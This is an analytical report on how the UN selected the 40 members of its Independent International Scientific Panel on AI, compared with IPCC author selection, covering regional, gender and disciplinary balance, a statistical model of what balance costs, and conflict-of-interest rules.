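The General Assembly listed its criteria without ranking them, but the UN says in its FAQ that reviewers first assessed all candidates on their expertise in AI and related fields. It says the 40 were then chosen for that expertise, an interdisciplinary perspective, the balance of regions and genders, the inclusion of both developing and developed countries, and "due consideration" for governments' nominations. Gill likewise told reporters that the experts were chosen for their globally recognised expertise in AI, and that geography and gender also played a part (Lennon, 2026, *AI ‘moving at the speed of light’ warns Guterres*).

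How much expertise counted depends on how the reviewers used it in the first step. If they used it as a threshold and, say, 400 people passed, they could have picked the 40 almost entirely by region, gender and discipline, and the best applicant in machine learning might have lost to the 200th best. If they ranked everyone and departed from the ranking only to correct an imbalance, expertise counted for much more. The UN's wording suggests something in between, because expertise appears again among the grounds for choosing the final 40. Outsiders cannot tell how much the second step affected the selection without knowing how many people passed the first.

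The UN probably drew up a shortlist. In its open call, it told applicants that it would contact "candidates under consideration" directly, which implies that officials approached a smaller group before choosing the 40 members. The UN has not said how many people were on the shortlist or whether anyone interviewed them.

Guterres recommended the 40 people for a three-year term in a Note by the Secretary-General, document A/80/619. He said on 4 February that they had deep expertise in fields including machine learning, data governance, public health, cybersecurity, childhood development and human rights (*Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*). The agenda in the United Nations' *General Assembly* shows that governments took up the note on 12 February as item 115(m).

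### What the UN has not published

The UN's public account of the selection contains no scores, shortlist or breakdown of applicants by gender or region. It also does not show which members were nominated by a government.

Keeping the scores private is reasonable, for the same reasons that apply to the IPCC. But publishing statistics on the applicant pool would embarrass nobody and would make the results much easier to interpret. For example, women hold 19 of the 40 seats. If women made up half of the applicants, they were about as likely as men to be chosen; if they made up 30%, they were about twice as likely. Either outcome could be defensible, but the published figures don't show which one occurred.

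Governments fought over the clause on nominations, but they cannot check what difference it made because the information on nominations is missing. Governments might have nominated five of the 40 members, or 35. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) reports that Ukraine's representative objected during the General Assembly's debate to "the expert nominated by the Russian Federation". The only Russian on the list is Andrei Neznamov, who works on AI governance at Sberbank, a state-owned bank.

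Naming every nominee might make members look like delegates of their governments, when they are supposed to serve in a personal capacity. But the UN could show whether a nomination helped by publishing how many applicants had a government's nomination and how many of those it chose.

The Group of 77, the developing countries' bloc, had asked for a transparent, inclusive and merit-based selection. In its statement on the day of the appointment, the Group of 77 (2026) credited Guterres with ensuring broad geographical representation. It repeated its demand for transparency but did not say whether he had met it.

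### Where the 40 members come from

The United Nations' official list, *Panel Members*, gives each person's nationality and a short biography. The 40 members have 37 nationalities. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, and the other 34 countries have one each. The list does not sort members by region, so the breakdown below uses the UN's five regional groups. It counts Türkiye and the United States under Western Europe and others, as the UN does in its elections.

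| UN regional group | Member states | Panel members | Of whom women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 8 | 5 |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 10 | 3 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 3 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 4 | 3 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 15 | 7 |
| Total | 193 | 40 | 19 |

The zero draft of the resolution would have given each region eight seats on a 40-member advisory committee. On the Panel, only Africa has eight. Western Europe and others, a group that also includes Canada, Australia and Israel, has 15 seats for 29 countries, while Latin America and the Caribbean has four for 33. The Panel has nearly equal numbers of women and men overall, but seven of the ten members from Asia and the Pacific are men.

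The General Assembly did not define "developing country", so the count depends on whose definition is used. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, classes Europe, North America, Australia, New Zealand, Israel, Japan and South Korea as developed in its statistics, and nearly everywhere else as developing. By that definition, 21 members come from developing countries and 19 from developed ones. The number from developing countries falls to 17 if it excludes members from Singapore, the United Arab Emirates, Chile, and Saint Kitts and Nevis, which the World Bank classes as high-income.

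Both counts rely on nationality, and many members work somewhere else. Kherroubi Garcia (2026), in *Tech Futures*, a column for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, counted members by where they are based. On that basis the United States has nine members instead of two and the United Kingdom has four instead of one. Africa drops from eight to three. More than half of the Panel is based in Europe and North America, and the number of countries falls from 37 to 26. (Maria Ressa told the General Assembly in June that the members came from 33 countries, which matches neither count.)

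For example, according to the members' biographies, Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal teaches at Princeton, Mennatallah El-Assady of Egypt at ETH Zürich and Rita Orji of Nigeria at Dalhousie University in Canada. Four members come from countries the UN lists as least developed (Burkina Faso, Ethiopia, Senegal and Uganda). Only one of them, Joyce Nakatumba Nabende, who heads an AI centre at Makerere University in Uganda, has her main job in such a country.

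Kherroubi Garcia sees the pattern as a sign of Africa's brain drain but does not think it makes the Panel less diverse. He argues that people who move abroad keep their identities and gain the experience of having lived in two places. This is a good argument if the purpose of a seat is fairness, since a Senegalese scientist at Princeton has as strong a claim to recognition as one in Dakar. It is weaker if the Panel wants members for their local knowledge, which can fade after years abroad.

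Some members are hard to place on either side. Tegawendé Bissyandé is a professor in Luxembourg but co-founded an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Ethiopia runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya. A few members supply both local knowledge and technical expertise through the same work. Vukosi Marivate leads a laboratory at the University of Pretoria that develops AI for African languages. He told IDRC, a Canadian funder of research in developing countries, that he looked forward to sharing perspectives from across the continent.

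### Disciplines and employers

Judging by their main field, 31 of the Panel's 40 members work in computer science, AI or data science. Two are physicists, and the other seven are a philosopher, a physician, a journalist, an economist, an environmental scientist, a specialist in AI governance and a researcher on children's lives online. A few members could be counted in more than one field. For example, the economist, Leslie Teo of Singapore, now manages the development of a large language model.

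The 31 specialise in different things. Juho Kim, Orji, Alvitta Ottley and El-Assady study how people interact with computers or make sense of data. Aleksandra Korolova studies the effects of AI on society, and Carlos Coello Coello designs optimisation methods inspired by biology. A panel made up mostly of computer scientists can therefore have few members who know any one branch of AI well.

Of the 40 members, 26 work mainly for universities. Seven work mainly for companies, which range from Google DeepMind to a coastal mapping firm run by Awa Bousso Dramé of Cabo Verde. Three work for public research bodies or programmes in Australia, China and Singapore, one for a health charity and one, Ressa, for a news organisation she co-founded. The biographies of the other two, Coello Coello and Haitao Song, list no current employer. Some members hold posts in both academia and business, such as Silvio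 Savarese, who is chief scientist at Salesforce and a professor at Stanford. This count classifies them by the post listed first in their biographies.

Princeton and ETH Zürich have two members each, the most the cap on affiliation allows. The cap does not seem to cover looser ties. ELLIS (2026), a network of European AI researchers, says four of the 40 belong to it: El-Assady, Anna Korhonen, Piotr Sankowski and Bernhard Schölkopf. El-Assady and Schölkopf are the two members from ETH Zürich, and the other two work elsewhere. A shared network is a much weaker tie than a shared employer, but people in the same network are likely to know the same work and recommend the same outside experts.

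The UN evidently did not equate outstanding expertise with seniority. Yoshua Bengio is the most cited computer scientist in the world, but Dieng, El-Assady, Korolova and Hoda Heidari are assistant professors, usually the most junior rank of professor. Being junior may be an advantage in a field that changes this fast, since much of what senior researchers learned early in their careers is now out of date.

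### How many work on advanced AI models

The Panel has to assess what the most capable AI systems can do and how safe they are, so it matters how many members work on such systems. One fairly strict rule is to count only people whose official biography points to current work on building general-purpose or generative models, or on testing them and making them safe. Five members qualify:

- Bengio, co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that he founded to develop safer AI
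- Qinghua Lu of Australia, who contributes to national and international work on AI safety
- Maximilian Nickel of Germany, who leads research at Meta on the alignment and governance of the most advanced models
- Savarese, an Italian who specialises in generative AI and in AI agents
- Teo, whose team builds SEA-LION, a language model for Southeast Asia

A looser rule would raise the count from five to ten. It would add Joëlle Barral, who leads AI research and healthcare work at Google DeepMind, and four academics whose biographies list machine learning itself as a main subject (Tuka Alhanai, Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Schölkopf). Five is best treated as a minimum, because the biographies are so short that they may leave out some members' work on evaluating models.

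None of the five on the strict count is American or Chinese, although the United States and China lead the development of advanced AI. The nationality cap limited each country to two seats, but it did not determine who filled them. The two Americans are Vipin Kumar, who works on AI for scientific discovery, and Martha Palmer, a computational linguist. Both are distinguished, but neither seems to work mainly on frontier systems, the most advanced general-purpose models. Perhaps few frontier researchers were willing to apply for an unpaid post, or perhaps the reviewers preferred academics. Figures on who applied would help to show which explanation is right.

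### Too little depth, or the right breadth?

In 2025, before the Panel had any members, the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative argued for more technical depth. Its *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* recommended filling a committee of 15 to 20 people and four working groups with technical experts. The UN has more than enough technical experts for such a committee if every computer scientist counts, but perhaps a third of what the proposal asked for if the term means people with inside knowledge of the most advanced models.

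In June, Bengio told the General Assembly that the members had split into seven working groups, only one of which covered advances in AI itself, according to the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*. With 40 people in seven groups, five specialists would nearly fill that one. But the groups on security, the economy and human rights also need to know what AI systems can do, and the same five people cannot sit in all of them.

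The Panel most needs deep expertise when the evidence comes from the companies that build the models. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, complain that the Panel relied heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them, such as benchmark scores, after the Panel itself had warned that developers carry out many of their own safety assessments. The Panel can hardly avoid such evidence, because outsiders often lack the access to produce their own. It can check whether a benchmark measures what its makers claim, but it needs people who have built or run such tests to do so.

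Tucker and colleagues have nearly the opposite worry about the line-up, and do not ask for more of these people. They write that the report emphasizes frontier AI and catastrophic risk, covers inequality and the everyday harms of existing systems much more thinly, and so mirrors the research agendas of some of the Panel's most prominent members. They want the Panel to explain how it ranked its topics, but they do not question anyone's integrity. One of the five critics, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that first proposed the Panel.

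The Panel's make-up alone does not explain the report's emphasis on advanced AI well. Only five of the 40 members specialise in advanced models, so if members had pushed their own subjects in proportion to their numbers, the Panel would have written more about applications and social effects. Either a few prominent members had far more influence than the rest, or members from other fields also concluded that advanced AI deserved the most attention, which would count in the report's favour. The critics are right that readers cannot tell which happened without an account of how the Panel set its priorities.

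Others have praised the list's breadth. Mexico's representative told the General Assembly that it struck a "solid balance" of technical, disciplinary and geographic perspectives, and welcomed the range of countries at different levels of technological development. Kherroubi Garcia also values the mix of disciplines, though he notes the clear bias towards computer science and engineering. He argues that each field covers only part of a subject, so a panel that draws on several will miss less.

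That argument is sound, but the Panel has few experts in some subjects. Only Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics seems to cover childhood development, one of the subjects Guterres listed. Coverage of economics is even weaker. One of the seven working groups covers jobs, productivity and development, yet Teo is the only member whose biography mentions a background in economics, and he was chief economist of a sovereign wealth fund, not a researcher on labour markets. The UN could have appointed two or three labour economists and still had more than 25 computer scientists. Outside experts could fill the gap, and Bengio said in June that the Panel might set up a way to consult them.

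## Measuring what balance changed and what it cost

A panel's final list shows how many members are women or Africans, but not whether the selectors favoured those groups. If 40% of the members are women, the selectors may have favoured women in a pool that was mostly men, or favoured men in a pool that was mostly women. Comparing selection rates, the share of each group's candidates who were chosen, distinguishes these cases. The ratio of two groups' rates shows which group's candidates had the better chance.

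The United Nations has not published a breakdown of applicants to its AI Panel, so outsiders can calculate only the overall selection rate, which is 1.5%. The IPCC has published enough figures to calculate rates for most groups.

### Selection rates for IPCC authors

For AR7, Working Group I chose 83 of the 321 women on its list of nominees (25.9%) and 110 of the 698 men (15.8%). Women on the list were 1.64 times as likely to be chosen as men, compared with 1.14 times in AR6. The rates in the table are calculated from counts that the IPCC gave governments in 2025 and, for AR6, from counts in its *Report by the Working Group Bureaux* (2018).

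| | Working Group I | Working Group II | Working Group III |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nominees | 18.9% | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Women | 25.9% | 19.1% | 20.4% |
| Men | 15.8% | 13.9% | 17.1% |
| Women's rate divided by men's, AR7 | 1.64 | 1.38 | 1.19 |
| Women's rate divided by men's, AR6 | 1.14 | 1.48 | 1.18 |
| Developing countries and economies in transition | 18.1% | 17.8% | 19.2% |
| Developed countries | 19.7% | 14.5% | 17.6% |
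| Newcomers | 14.0% | 12.7% | 19.5% |
| Experienced nominees | 43.1% | 33.1% | 16.8% |

All three groups chose women at a higher rate than men. If women and men had been equally likely to be chosen, a gap as large as Working Group I's would arise by chance in fewer than one in a thousand selections. The gap in Working Group III is small enough to be due to chance, and so was Working Group I's gap in AR6.

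Nominees from developing countries and economies in transition were chosen at about the same rate as those from developed countries. In Working Group I, the Bureau chose 88 of 485 nominees (18%) from the poorer group and 105 of 534 (20%) from the richer one, a difference that could easily be chance. Working Group II slightly favoured the poorer group, whereas in AR6 it had favoured the richer one.

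Experience made by far the largest difference. Working Group I chose 75 of the 174 nominees who had already held one of the three author posts, but only 118 of the 845 who had not, so an experienced nominee was three times as likely to be chosen as a newcomer. The Bureau was supposed to mix the two, and newcomers made up 83% of the pool, so choosing both at equal rates would have given the ten chapters about 33 experienced people between them. But favouring experience can make it harder to balance men and women. Only a third of AR6's authors were women, so if the experienced nominees were a similar mix, favouring them favoured men, and the Bureau had to make up for it by choosing more women from among the newcomers.

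Working Group III's figures seem to show the opposite, with newcomers doing slightly better, probably because it counted them differently. The other two groups count anyone who has never been an author as new, while Working Group III does not define the term. It counts 56% of its nominees as new, close to the 60% of Working Group II nominees who, according to the IPCC, had no IPCC experience of any kind, even as a reviewer. In AR6, Working Group III chose 17% of newcomers and 43% of other nominees, much like the other groups.

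These are rates per nomination, so they understate the chances of anyone who was a candidate in more than one Working Group. In AR6, 189 of Working Group I's candidates had also applied to Working Group II and 84 to Working Group III, according to the IPCC's report on that selection. The totals are also not quite comparable between cycles, because Working Group I received 996 nominations for AR6 but counted only the 911 that were complete, while the 1,019 for AR7 may include incomplete ones. Competition also grew, and the overall rate fell from about 25% to 18%, so the ratio between two groups' rates is a better guide to change than either group's own rate.

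### Which regions gained and lost seats

Selection rates were similar for richer and poorer countries but differed widely between regions. The next table combines Working Groups I and II. Its last column shows how many authors each region would have had if the Bureaus had chosen the same share of nominees from every region.

| Region | Selection rate, AR6 | Selection rate, AR7 | Authors, AR7 | Authors at equal rates |
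|---|---|---|---|---|
| South-West Pacific | 33.3% | 27.0% | 53 | 34 |
| South America | 26.9% | 23.4% | 50 | 37 |
| Africa | 32.3% | 23.1% | 66 | 49 |
| North and Central America, Caribbean | 27.1% | 21.1% | 78 | 64 |
| Europe | 25.5% | 14.8% | 122 | 142 |
| Asia | 18.2% | 10.9% | 73 | 116 |

An African nominee was more than twice as likely to be selected as an Asian nominee. If nominees from every region had been selected at the same rate, Asia would have had 43 more places and Europe 20 more, while the region that includes the United States and Canada would have had 14 fewer. Regional balance therefore moved places away from the two regions with the most nominees, rather than simply from rich countries to poor ones, and the larger loss fell on Asia, where most of the world's people live.

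Working Group III has not published its nominations by region. But the IPCC has given each region's share of all 664 authors, so subtracting the other two groups' authors shows how many Working Group III chose from each region. It chose 71 people from Europe, 48 from Asia, 38 from Africa, 28 from North and Central America and the Caribbean, 21 from the South-West Pacific and 16 from South America. Asia had 22% of the places, compared with 17% in the other two groups.

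### Balance from the pool and balance from the choice

Women made up 33% of AR6 authors and 46% of AR7 authors. Either the pool contained more women or the Bureaus favoured them more, and selection rates can separate the two. The ratio of women to men among those chosen equals the ratio in the pool multiplied by women's selection rate divided by men's. Combining AR7's pool with AR6's selection rate ratio shows what AR7's share of women would have been if only the pool had changed.

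For the three groups together, that calculation gives 44% women, so the change in the pool explains most of the rise. In Working Group III, it explains nearly all of the rise. In Working Group II, the change in the pool alone would have raised women's share from 41% to 54%, but the share reached only 52% because the Bureau favoured women a little less than before.

Working Group I is the exception. Its larger pool of women alone would have raised their share from 27% to only 34%, but the Bureau's choices raised it to 43%. The group says its members paid special attention to gender. The IPCC's Gender Action Team, which oversees gender policy, also reviewed statistics on the draft teams before the Bureau finished them, and the IPCC says the exchange improved the balance. But the Gender Action Team reviewed the statistics for all three groups, so its review does not explain why only one changed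 so much.

The share of authors from developing countries and economies in transition depended almost entirely on their share of nominations. These countries supplied 43% of nominations and 45% of authors in AR6, and 49% and 51% in AR7. A special report whose authors the IPCC chose in 2017 followed the same pattern. According to the IPCC (2017), 55% of nominees and 57% of those selected came from these countries, while women were 30% of nominees and 33% of those selected.

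Africa's gains also came mainly from the pool of nominees. Its share of authors in Working Groups I and II rose from 10% to 15%, and the growth in African nominations alone would have raised it to 14%. The people who encourage and submit nominations therefore have more influence over a report's balance than one would expect from the arguments about selection criteria. A Bureau can still correct an unbalanced pool, as Working Group I did, but only by choosing a much larger share of one group's nominees than of another's.

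### Why unequal rates do not show lower merit

A ratio of 1.64 cannot show that Working Group I accepted weaker women, because the two groups of nominees may have differed before the Bureau saw them. If focal points nominated only outstanding women but nominated men more freely, the women in the pool would be stronger on average, and a Bureau that ignored gender would select women at a higher rate.

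Differences between chapters can have the same effect. Suppose 20 women and 20 men are nominated for 20 places in one chapter, and 24 women and 136 men are nominated for 20 places in another. If each chapter chooses women and men at equal rates, the first takes 10 women and 10 men, and the second takes 3 women and 17 men. Overall, 30% of the women and 17% of the men get a place, a ratio of 1.7, although neither chapter favoured women. The IPCC's published totals do not give nominees by chapter, so nobody outside the IPCC can check for this.

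We can likewise infer little about Asian scientists from Asia's low rate, because a region with many nominees will have a low rate whenever selectors want every region on a team. The experienced nominees' high rates don't prove that they knew more. Some probably did, but a Bureau also values people who already know the procedures.

Even a deliberate preference need not lower the standard, because a chapter may have 50 nominees who could do the work well and only 19 places. The Bureau then has to choose among them on some other ground. Finding out whether balance lowered the standard would require comparing the last few people chosen from each group, on a measure that predicts good assessment work.

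In AR6 the Bureaus had a rough measure, the h-index, which is the largest number h for which a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. Working Group I's staff looked it up for every nominee. Working Group II, according to the IPCC, added it for its members' priority nominees but counted only 2012 to 2017, which reduces the advantage of a long career. Neither group published averages for the women and men it chose.

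Those averages would help, but they would not be conclusive, because citation databases miss much of the work that matters in some countries. The InterAcademy Partnership told scientists from developing countries that national assessments and local knowledge, as well as papers, were important in selection.

Better evidence probably exists inside the IPCC. For AR6, Working Group I's co-chairs wrote a summary for each proposed team, explaining their reasons and compromises. These summaries could show when the co-chairs chose balance over a specialist, or the reverse. The group's report to governments describes the summaries but gives only totals.

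### Citizenship or workplace

Every figure for countries also depends on whether experts are counted by citizenship or by where they work. The IPCC counts 51% of AR7 authors as coming from developing countries and economies in transition. Tandon finds that half are citizens of countries in the global south but only 42% work there. The IPCC's list gives both countries for each author, so anyone can count either way.

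The first two figures are close partly by coincidence, because they use different groups of countries. The IPCC counts economies in transition (formerly communist countries that were moving to a market economy) with the developing countries, while Tandon puts all of Europe, including some of these economies, in the global north. Her two figures use the same definition, so the gap between them is more informative. It is about 50 authors, the number of southern citizens working in the north minus the number of northern citizens working in the south.

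Some of the movement is towards countries outside the rich West. Nine of the 29 authors with Indian citizenship work abroad, some of them in Nepal and Malaysia. Saudi Arabia has 13 authors by workplace and only five by citizenship, so a count by citizenship would miss most of the influence that Saudi institutions have. The Kenyan at a British university would not appear as Kenyan in a count by workplace.

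Tandon classifies authors by where they work because the IPCC did not publish citizenship for its earlier reports. By that measure, 42% is a record for a full assessment. The trend therefore shows real progress in where authors work, and does not depend on southern scientists moving north.

*IPCC Expert Meeting on Gender, Diversity, Equity and Inclusivity Meeting Report* (Ürge-Vorsatz, Camilloni and colleagues, 2026) describes a September 2025 meeting that discussed this question, though participants did not always agree. The meeting's draft recommendations, which the IPCC sent to governments in March 2026, called for the Bureau to consider whether citizenship or residence serves its aims better, and for a consistent rule on dual citizens. The argument for residence was that authors who live in poorer countries bring local perspectives and speak for the reports at home. Another concern in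 the draft was that trust fund money may reach institutions in rich countries when eligibility depends on citizenship.

Switching to residence would also have a drawback. A Ghanaian scientist in London would count as British and compete for a place with everyone else in the UK, which already has 59 authors. The IPCC could publish both figures instead of choosing one, and this would take very little work because it already holds the data.

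The totals can also change after selection. When the Working Group III Bureau chose its AR6 authors, 48% of the 226 came from developing countries and economies in transition. A later IPCC page gives 41% of 278. The posts listed there add up to only 237, so the 278 may include people who were not authors, but the seven-point drop deserves an explanation.

In October 2025 and again in March 2026, the Gender Action Team reported that women had made up 44% of AR6 authors. The correct figure is 33%, which appears in the IPCC's press release and matches the total from the three groups' own figures (239 women among 717 people). Someone probably copied the wrong number, because the press release also gives 44% as the share from developing countries and economies in transition. The mistake makes a rise of about 13 percentage points in women's share since AR6 look like a rise of two.

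### An illustrative model of what balance costs

None of these figures measures how much expertise a panel gives up for balance, but a simple model can give a sense of scale. Suppose 2,600 people apply for 40 seats, as for the UN AI Panel, and their expertise scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The distribution is the same for women and men, and for every country. The selectors can see the scores and want the highest average. The 30% share of women and the 40% share for one country used below are invented.

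Without any rule on balance, the selectors take the best 40, or 1.54% of the pool. On a bell curve, 1.54% of people score more than 2.16 standard deviations above the mean. Their average score is φ(z)/p, where p is the fraction chosen and φ(z) is the height of the curve at the cut-off z. This gives 0.0387/0.0154, or about 2.52. Because the pool is finite, the expected average is slightly lower, at 2.51.

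If women make up 30% of applicants and must have half the seats, the selectors take the best 20 of 780 women and the best 20 of 1,820 men. The same calculation applies to each group. If a nationality cap limits a country that supplies 40% of applicants to two members, the selectors take the best two of its 1,040 applicants and the best 38 of the other 1,560.

| Rule | Group | Chosen | Share chosen | Cut-off | Average score |
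|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Everyone | 40 of 2,600 | 1.54% | 2.16 | 2.51 |
| Equal numbers | Women | 20 of 780 | 2.56% | 1.95 | 2.32 |
| Equal numbers | Men | 20 of 1,820 | 1.10% | 2.29 | 2.62 |
| Nationality cap | Large country | 2 of 1,040 | 0.19% | 2.89 | 3.10 |
| Nationality cap | All other countries | 38 of 1,560 | 2.44% | 1.97 | 2.34 |

With equal numbers of women and men, the panel's average is 2.47, which is 0.04 standard deviations below the unrestricted panel's. With the cap it is 2.38, or 0.13 below. Someone with the unrestricted panel's average score would score higher than 99.4% of applicants, compared with 99.3% for the gender-balanced panel's average and 99.1% for the capped panel's.

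The losses are small because a large pool has many strong people just below the cut-off. Gender balance replaces about eight men near the bottom of the list with eight women who score slightly lower. The cap lowers scores more because it also removes people from near the top. Without the cap, the large country would get 16 seats on average. The 14 people removed score about 2.4 on average, and their replacements score about 2.1.

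A cap also applies to every country, so if a second country supplied another 20% of applicants and could have only two members, the loss would rise from 0.13 to about 0.23. However, the UN limits how many members may share a nationality or an employer, not how many may work in one country. It lists two Americans on the AI Panel, but eight members hold posts at American universities. Because the UN could still draw on some of the expertise in American laboratories by choosing people of other nationalities, the nationality cap probably caused a smaller loss than a cap on the number working in each country would have.

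The same method gives a rough figure for the IPCC. Working Group I chose 83 women, but would have chosen about 61 if it had selected female and male nominees at the same rate. If the female and male nominees were equally good on average, this large gap in selection rates lowered the authors' average score by only about 0.02 standard deviations.

The model counts the losses from balancing the panel but none of the benefits, such as local knowledge or the languages its members can read. It also treats a panel's quality as the average of its members' scores, although a panel of 40 experts on the same narrow subject would be useless.

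### When balance costs more, less or nothing

Balance lowers the average score more when the pool is small. If a panel needs two specialists in some field and has 20 applicants, six of them women, the best two score 1.64 on average. The best man and the best woman average 1.49, so balance lowers the average by 0.15, almost four times as much as in the large pool with the same share of women. If only three of the 20 are women, the drop is 0.32. Small pools like this are common in the IPCC. Working Group I had 95 African nominees for ten chapters, and a chapter on a narrow subject may have had one or two in the right field.

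Covering many disciplines also leaves fewer candidates for each place. If the UN divided its 2,600 applicants into 40 equal fields and took the best of the 65 people in each, the average score would fall by 0.16. That is a larger drop than either the gender rule or the cap causes, yet few people would call it a sacrifice of expertise. Rules on gender and nationality lower the average least when selectors can choose which field each rule affects. They can appoint a woman in a field where the best woman is as good as the best man, and disregard gender in fields where the gap between them is large.

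The results also change if scores are distributed differently across groups. Applicants from a country with many leading laboratories may be better on average. If they score half a standard deviation higher than everyone else, the loss from the cap of two is about 0.38 instead of 0.13. Female applicants may also be better on average, if people who expect to be turned down apply only when they are very well qualified. If women scored a third of a standard deviation higher than men, they would take half the seats on scores alone and the gender rule would cause no loss.

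Scores may also be biased. Suppose reviewers mark every woman 0.3 too low. They would choose about seven women instead of the 12 expected from a fair ranking, and the panel's true average would fall by 0.02. Reserving 12 seats for women would recover most of that loss, but reserving 20 would leave the average 0.02 below that of the biased selection. *Quota-based debiasing can decrease representation of already underrepresented groups* (2020) compares biased selections with unbiased ones and likewise finds that quotas can raise or lower the average quality of those chosen.

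As that paper's title suggests, a quota for one group can also harm another. Selectors under pressure to find women might find most of them in rich countries. In Working Group I, women's advantage grew between AR6 and AR7, while a slight advantage for developing countries and economies in transition disappeared. That could be a coincidence, and the opposite happened in Working Group II. A table of women and men by region, for nominees and authors, would show whether improving one kind of balance had worsened the other.

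Even unbiased scores contain error, because a reviewer may misjudge a CV. *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (2022) treats a score as true quality plus random error. If quality has variance η² and the error has variance σ², the best estimates a selector can make have variance η⁴/(η² + σ²), which is smaller than η². If both variances are 1, the standard deviation of these estimates is 0.71, so everything in the model shrinks by 29%. The cap then lowers the quality of the selected group by 0.09, and gender balance lowers it by 0.03. But the true quality of the 40 people with the highest scores falls from 2.51 to 1.78, because some of them scored well by luck. In this example, the drop from error is about eight times the drop from the cap.

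The effect of scoring error is harder to predict when the error is larger for some groups than for others, which is likely if reviewers know some universities and journals much better than others. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) considers two groups whose scores differ only in how much error they contain. Suppose the UN pool has 1,300 people in each group, with an error variance of 1 in the unfamiliar group and 0.25 in the familiar one. Reviewers who take scores at face value would give about 32 of the 40 seats to the unfamiliar group, because larger errors put more of its members among the top scorers. Balancing the panel at 20 seats per group would raise its average true quality by about 0.17.

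Reviewers who know about the error and discount uncertain scores will do the reverse, giving about 32 seats to the familiar group. The loss from equal numbers is then about 0.07. This seems closer to how cautious officials treat a CV from a university they have never heard of. The discount is sensible given what they know, but it gives a brilliant person from an obscure institution less chance of selection than an equally brilliant person from Stanford.

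More accurate scores would help with both problems. If a second reviewer scored every application independently and the selectors used the average, the error variance would halve. With equal error for everyone, the true quality of the 40 would rise from 1.78 to 2.05, a gain about three times the loss from the cap. A selector worried that balance reduces expertise would gain more by having each CV read twice than by dropping the rules on gender and nationality.

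## Checking conflicts of interest and confirming the list

People who know an industry well have often worked in it, and many still do. If selectors look only at expertise, they will choose some people whose employers, funders or investments could gain from the panel's findings. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* warns that allegations of conflict or bias can undermine a report even when the panel is competent. The IPCC and the UN both require their experts to disclose such interests. The IPCC also has rules on who judges them and what happens next, but the UN's published rules for its AI Panel cover only disclosure.

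### How the IPCC checks its authors

The IPCC adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in May 2011, after the outside review of 2010, and agreed on detailed procedures that November. According to the IPCC (2011), the task group that drafted the policy considered the rules international organisations apply to their salaried staff but decided not to copy them, because it thought they did not suit volunteer scientists and might discourage them from taking part. In the current version, the IPCC (2024) still aims to keep the paperwork light enough not to harm geographic balance. That worry is reasonable, because the only employer of energy modellers in a small country may be a ministry or the national oil company, and a strict rule about employers could leave the country with no candidates.

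The policy covers Bureau members, authors and the professional staff of the technical support units. It does not cover contributing authors.

Each person fills in a form before appointment. They must state whether an organisation with an interest in their IPCC subject employs them, uses them as a consultant or supports their research. They also list relevant investments, patents, expert testimony for companies and seats on boards, including those of advocacy groups, and say who pays for their IPCC travel. The guidance in the IPCC's *Conflict of Interest Disclosure Form* (2024) also requires them to declare relevant interests of their employers and funders. Only current interests count, including a pending job application but normally not a job that ended years ago.

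The IPCC distinguishes a conflict of interest from a bias, meaning a strongly held point of view. An economist who has long argued for carbon taxes has a bias but no conflict, unless she would profit from the tax. A Bureau is supposed to deal with bias by putting people with different views on the same team.

The Working Group Bureau must evaluate the conflict-of-interest forms of its chosen authors before they start work. If it sees a problem, it discusses possible remedies with the author, such as selling shares or staying out of discussions that touch on the interest. An author whose conflict has no remedy usually cannot serve. A Conflict of Interest Committee can make an exception for someone whose contribution is unique if it decides that the conflict will not harm the report, but it must then publish the conflict and its reasons.

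This committee also vets candidates for the Bureau before governments vote on them, and it hears appeals from authors. Its members are the elected members of the IPCC's Executive Committee, who numbered 13 when the IPCC (2016) reviewed the policy, and two legal experts from the IPCC's parent organisations. Members may not take part in considering their own cases.

The procedure is thorough, but the Working Group Bureaus that apply it have a stake in the outcome. A Bureau that has spent ten weeks balancing its chapters will be reluctant to find that the only expert on some subject has to leave. The committee could be more detached, but it decides an author's case only if the Bureau refers it or the author appeals, and an author the Bureau has cleared has no reason to appeal. Otherwise, the committee relies on an annual report from each Bureau.

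The policy also defines a conflict loosely. One paragraph covers any current interest that could significantly impair a person's objectivity or give anyone an unfair advantage. In the next, a conflict exists where the individual could make a direct and material gain. A salaried employee of an oil company might have a conflict under only the broader wording, since her pay is unlikely to depend on a chapter's content. Outsiders cannot tell which definition a Bureau uses, because the forms and deliberations are confidential. The secretariat destroys the records five years after the assessment cycle ends.

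### Disclosure without a named judge

Early drafts of the resolution on the UN AI Panel only encouraged candidates to disclose their conflicts of interest. The UN General Assembly's final text requires them to disclose all financial, professional and personal conflicts as part of their nomination, and to keep doing so once appointed. On paper this is stricter than the IPCC's rule, which requires people to report only significant and relevant interests.

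However, the General Assembly did not decide who should read the disclosures, how serious a conflict must be to exclude someone, or what a member with a lesser conflict should do. In its FAQ, the United Nations treats disclosure itself and service in a personal capacity as the safeguards. The three UN offices that reviewed the applications presumably saw what the candidates had declared, but neither document names a reviewer. In July 2026, Tucker and colleagues found no published declarations of members' interests.

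| | IPCC | UN AI Panel |
|---|---|---|
| What people disclose | Current interests that are significant and relevant | All conflicts of interest |
| When | Before appointment, with yearly updates | In the nomination, then on a continuing basis |
| Who judges | The Working Group Bureau for authors; a committee for Bureau members | Not specified |
| Possible results | Selling the interest, staying out of some discussions, exclusion, or a published exception | Not specified |
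| Appeal | To the committee, or to the IPCC Bureau for the committee's own decisions | Not specified |
| What the public sees | Only the conflicts that the committee tolerates | No declarations as of July 2026 |

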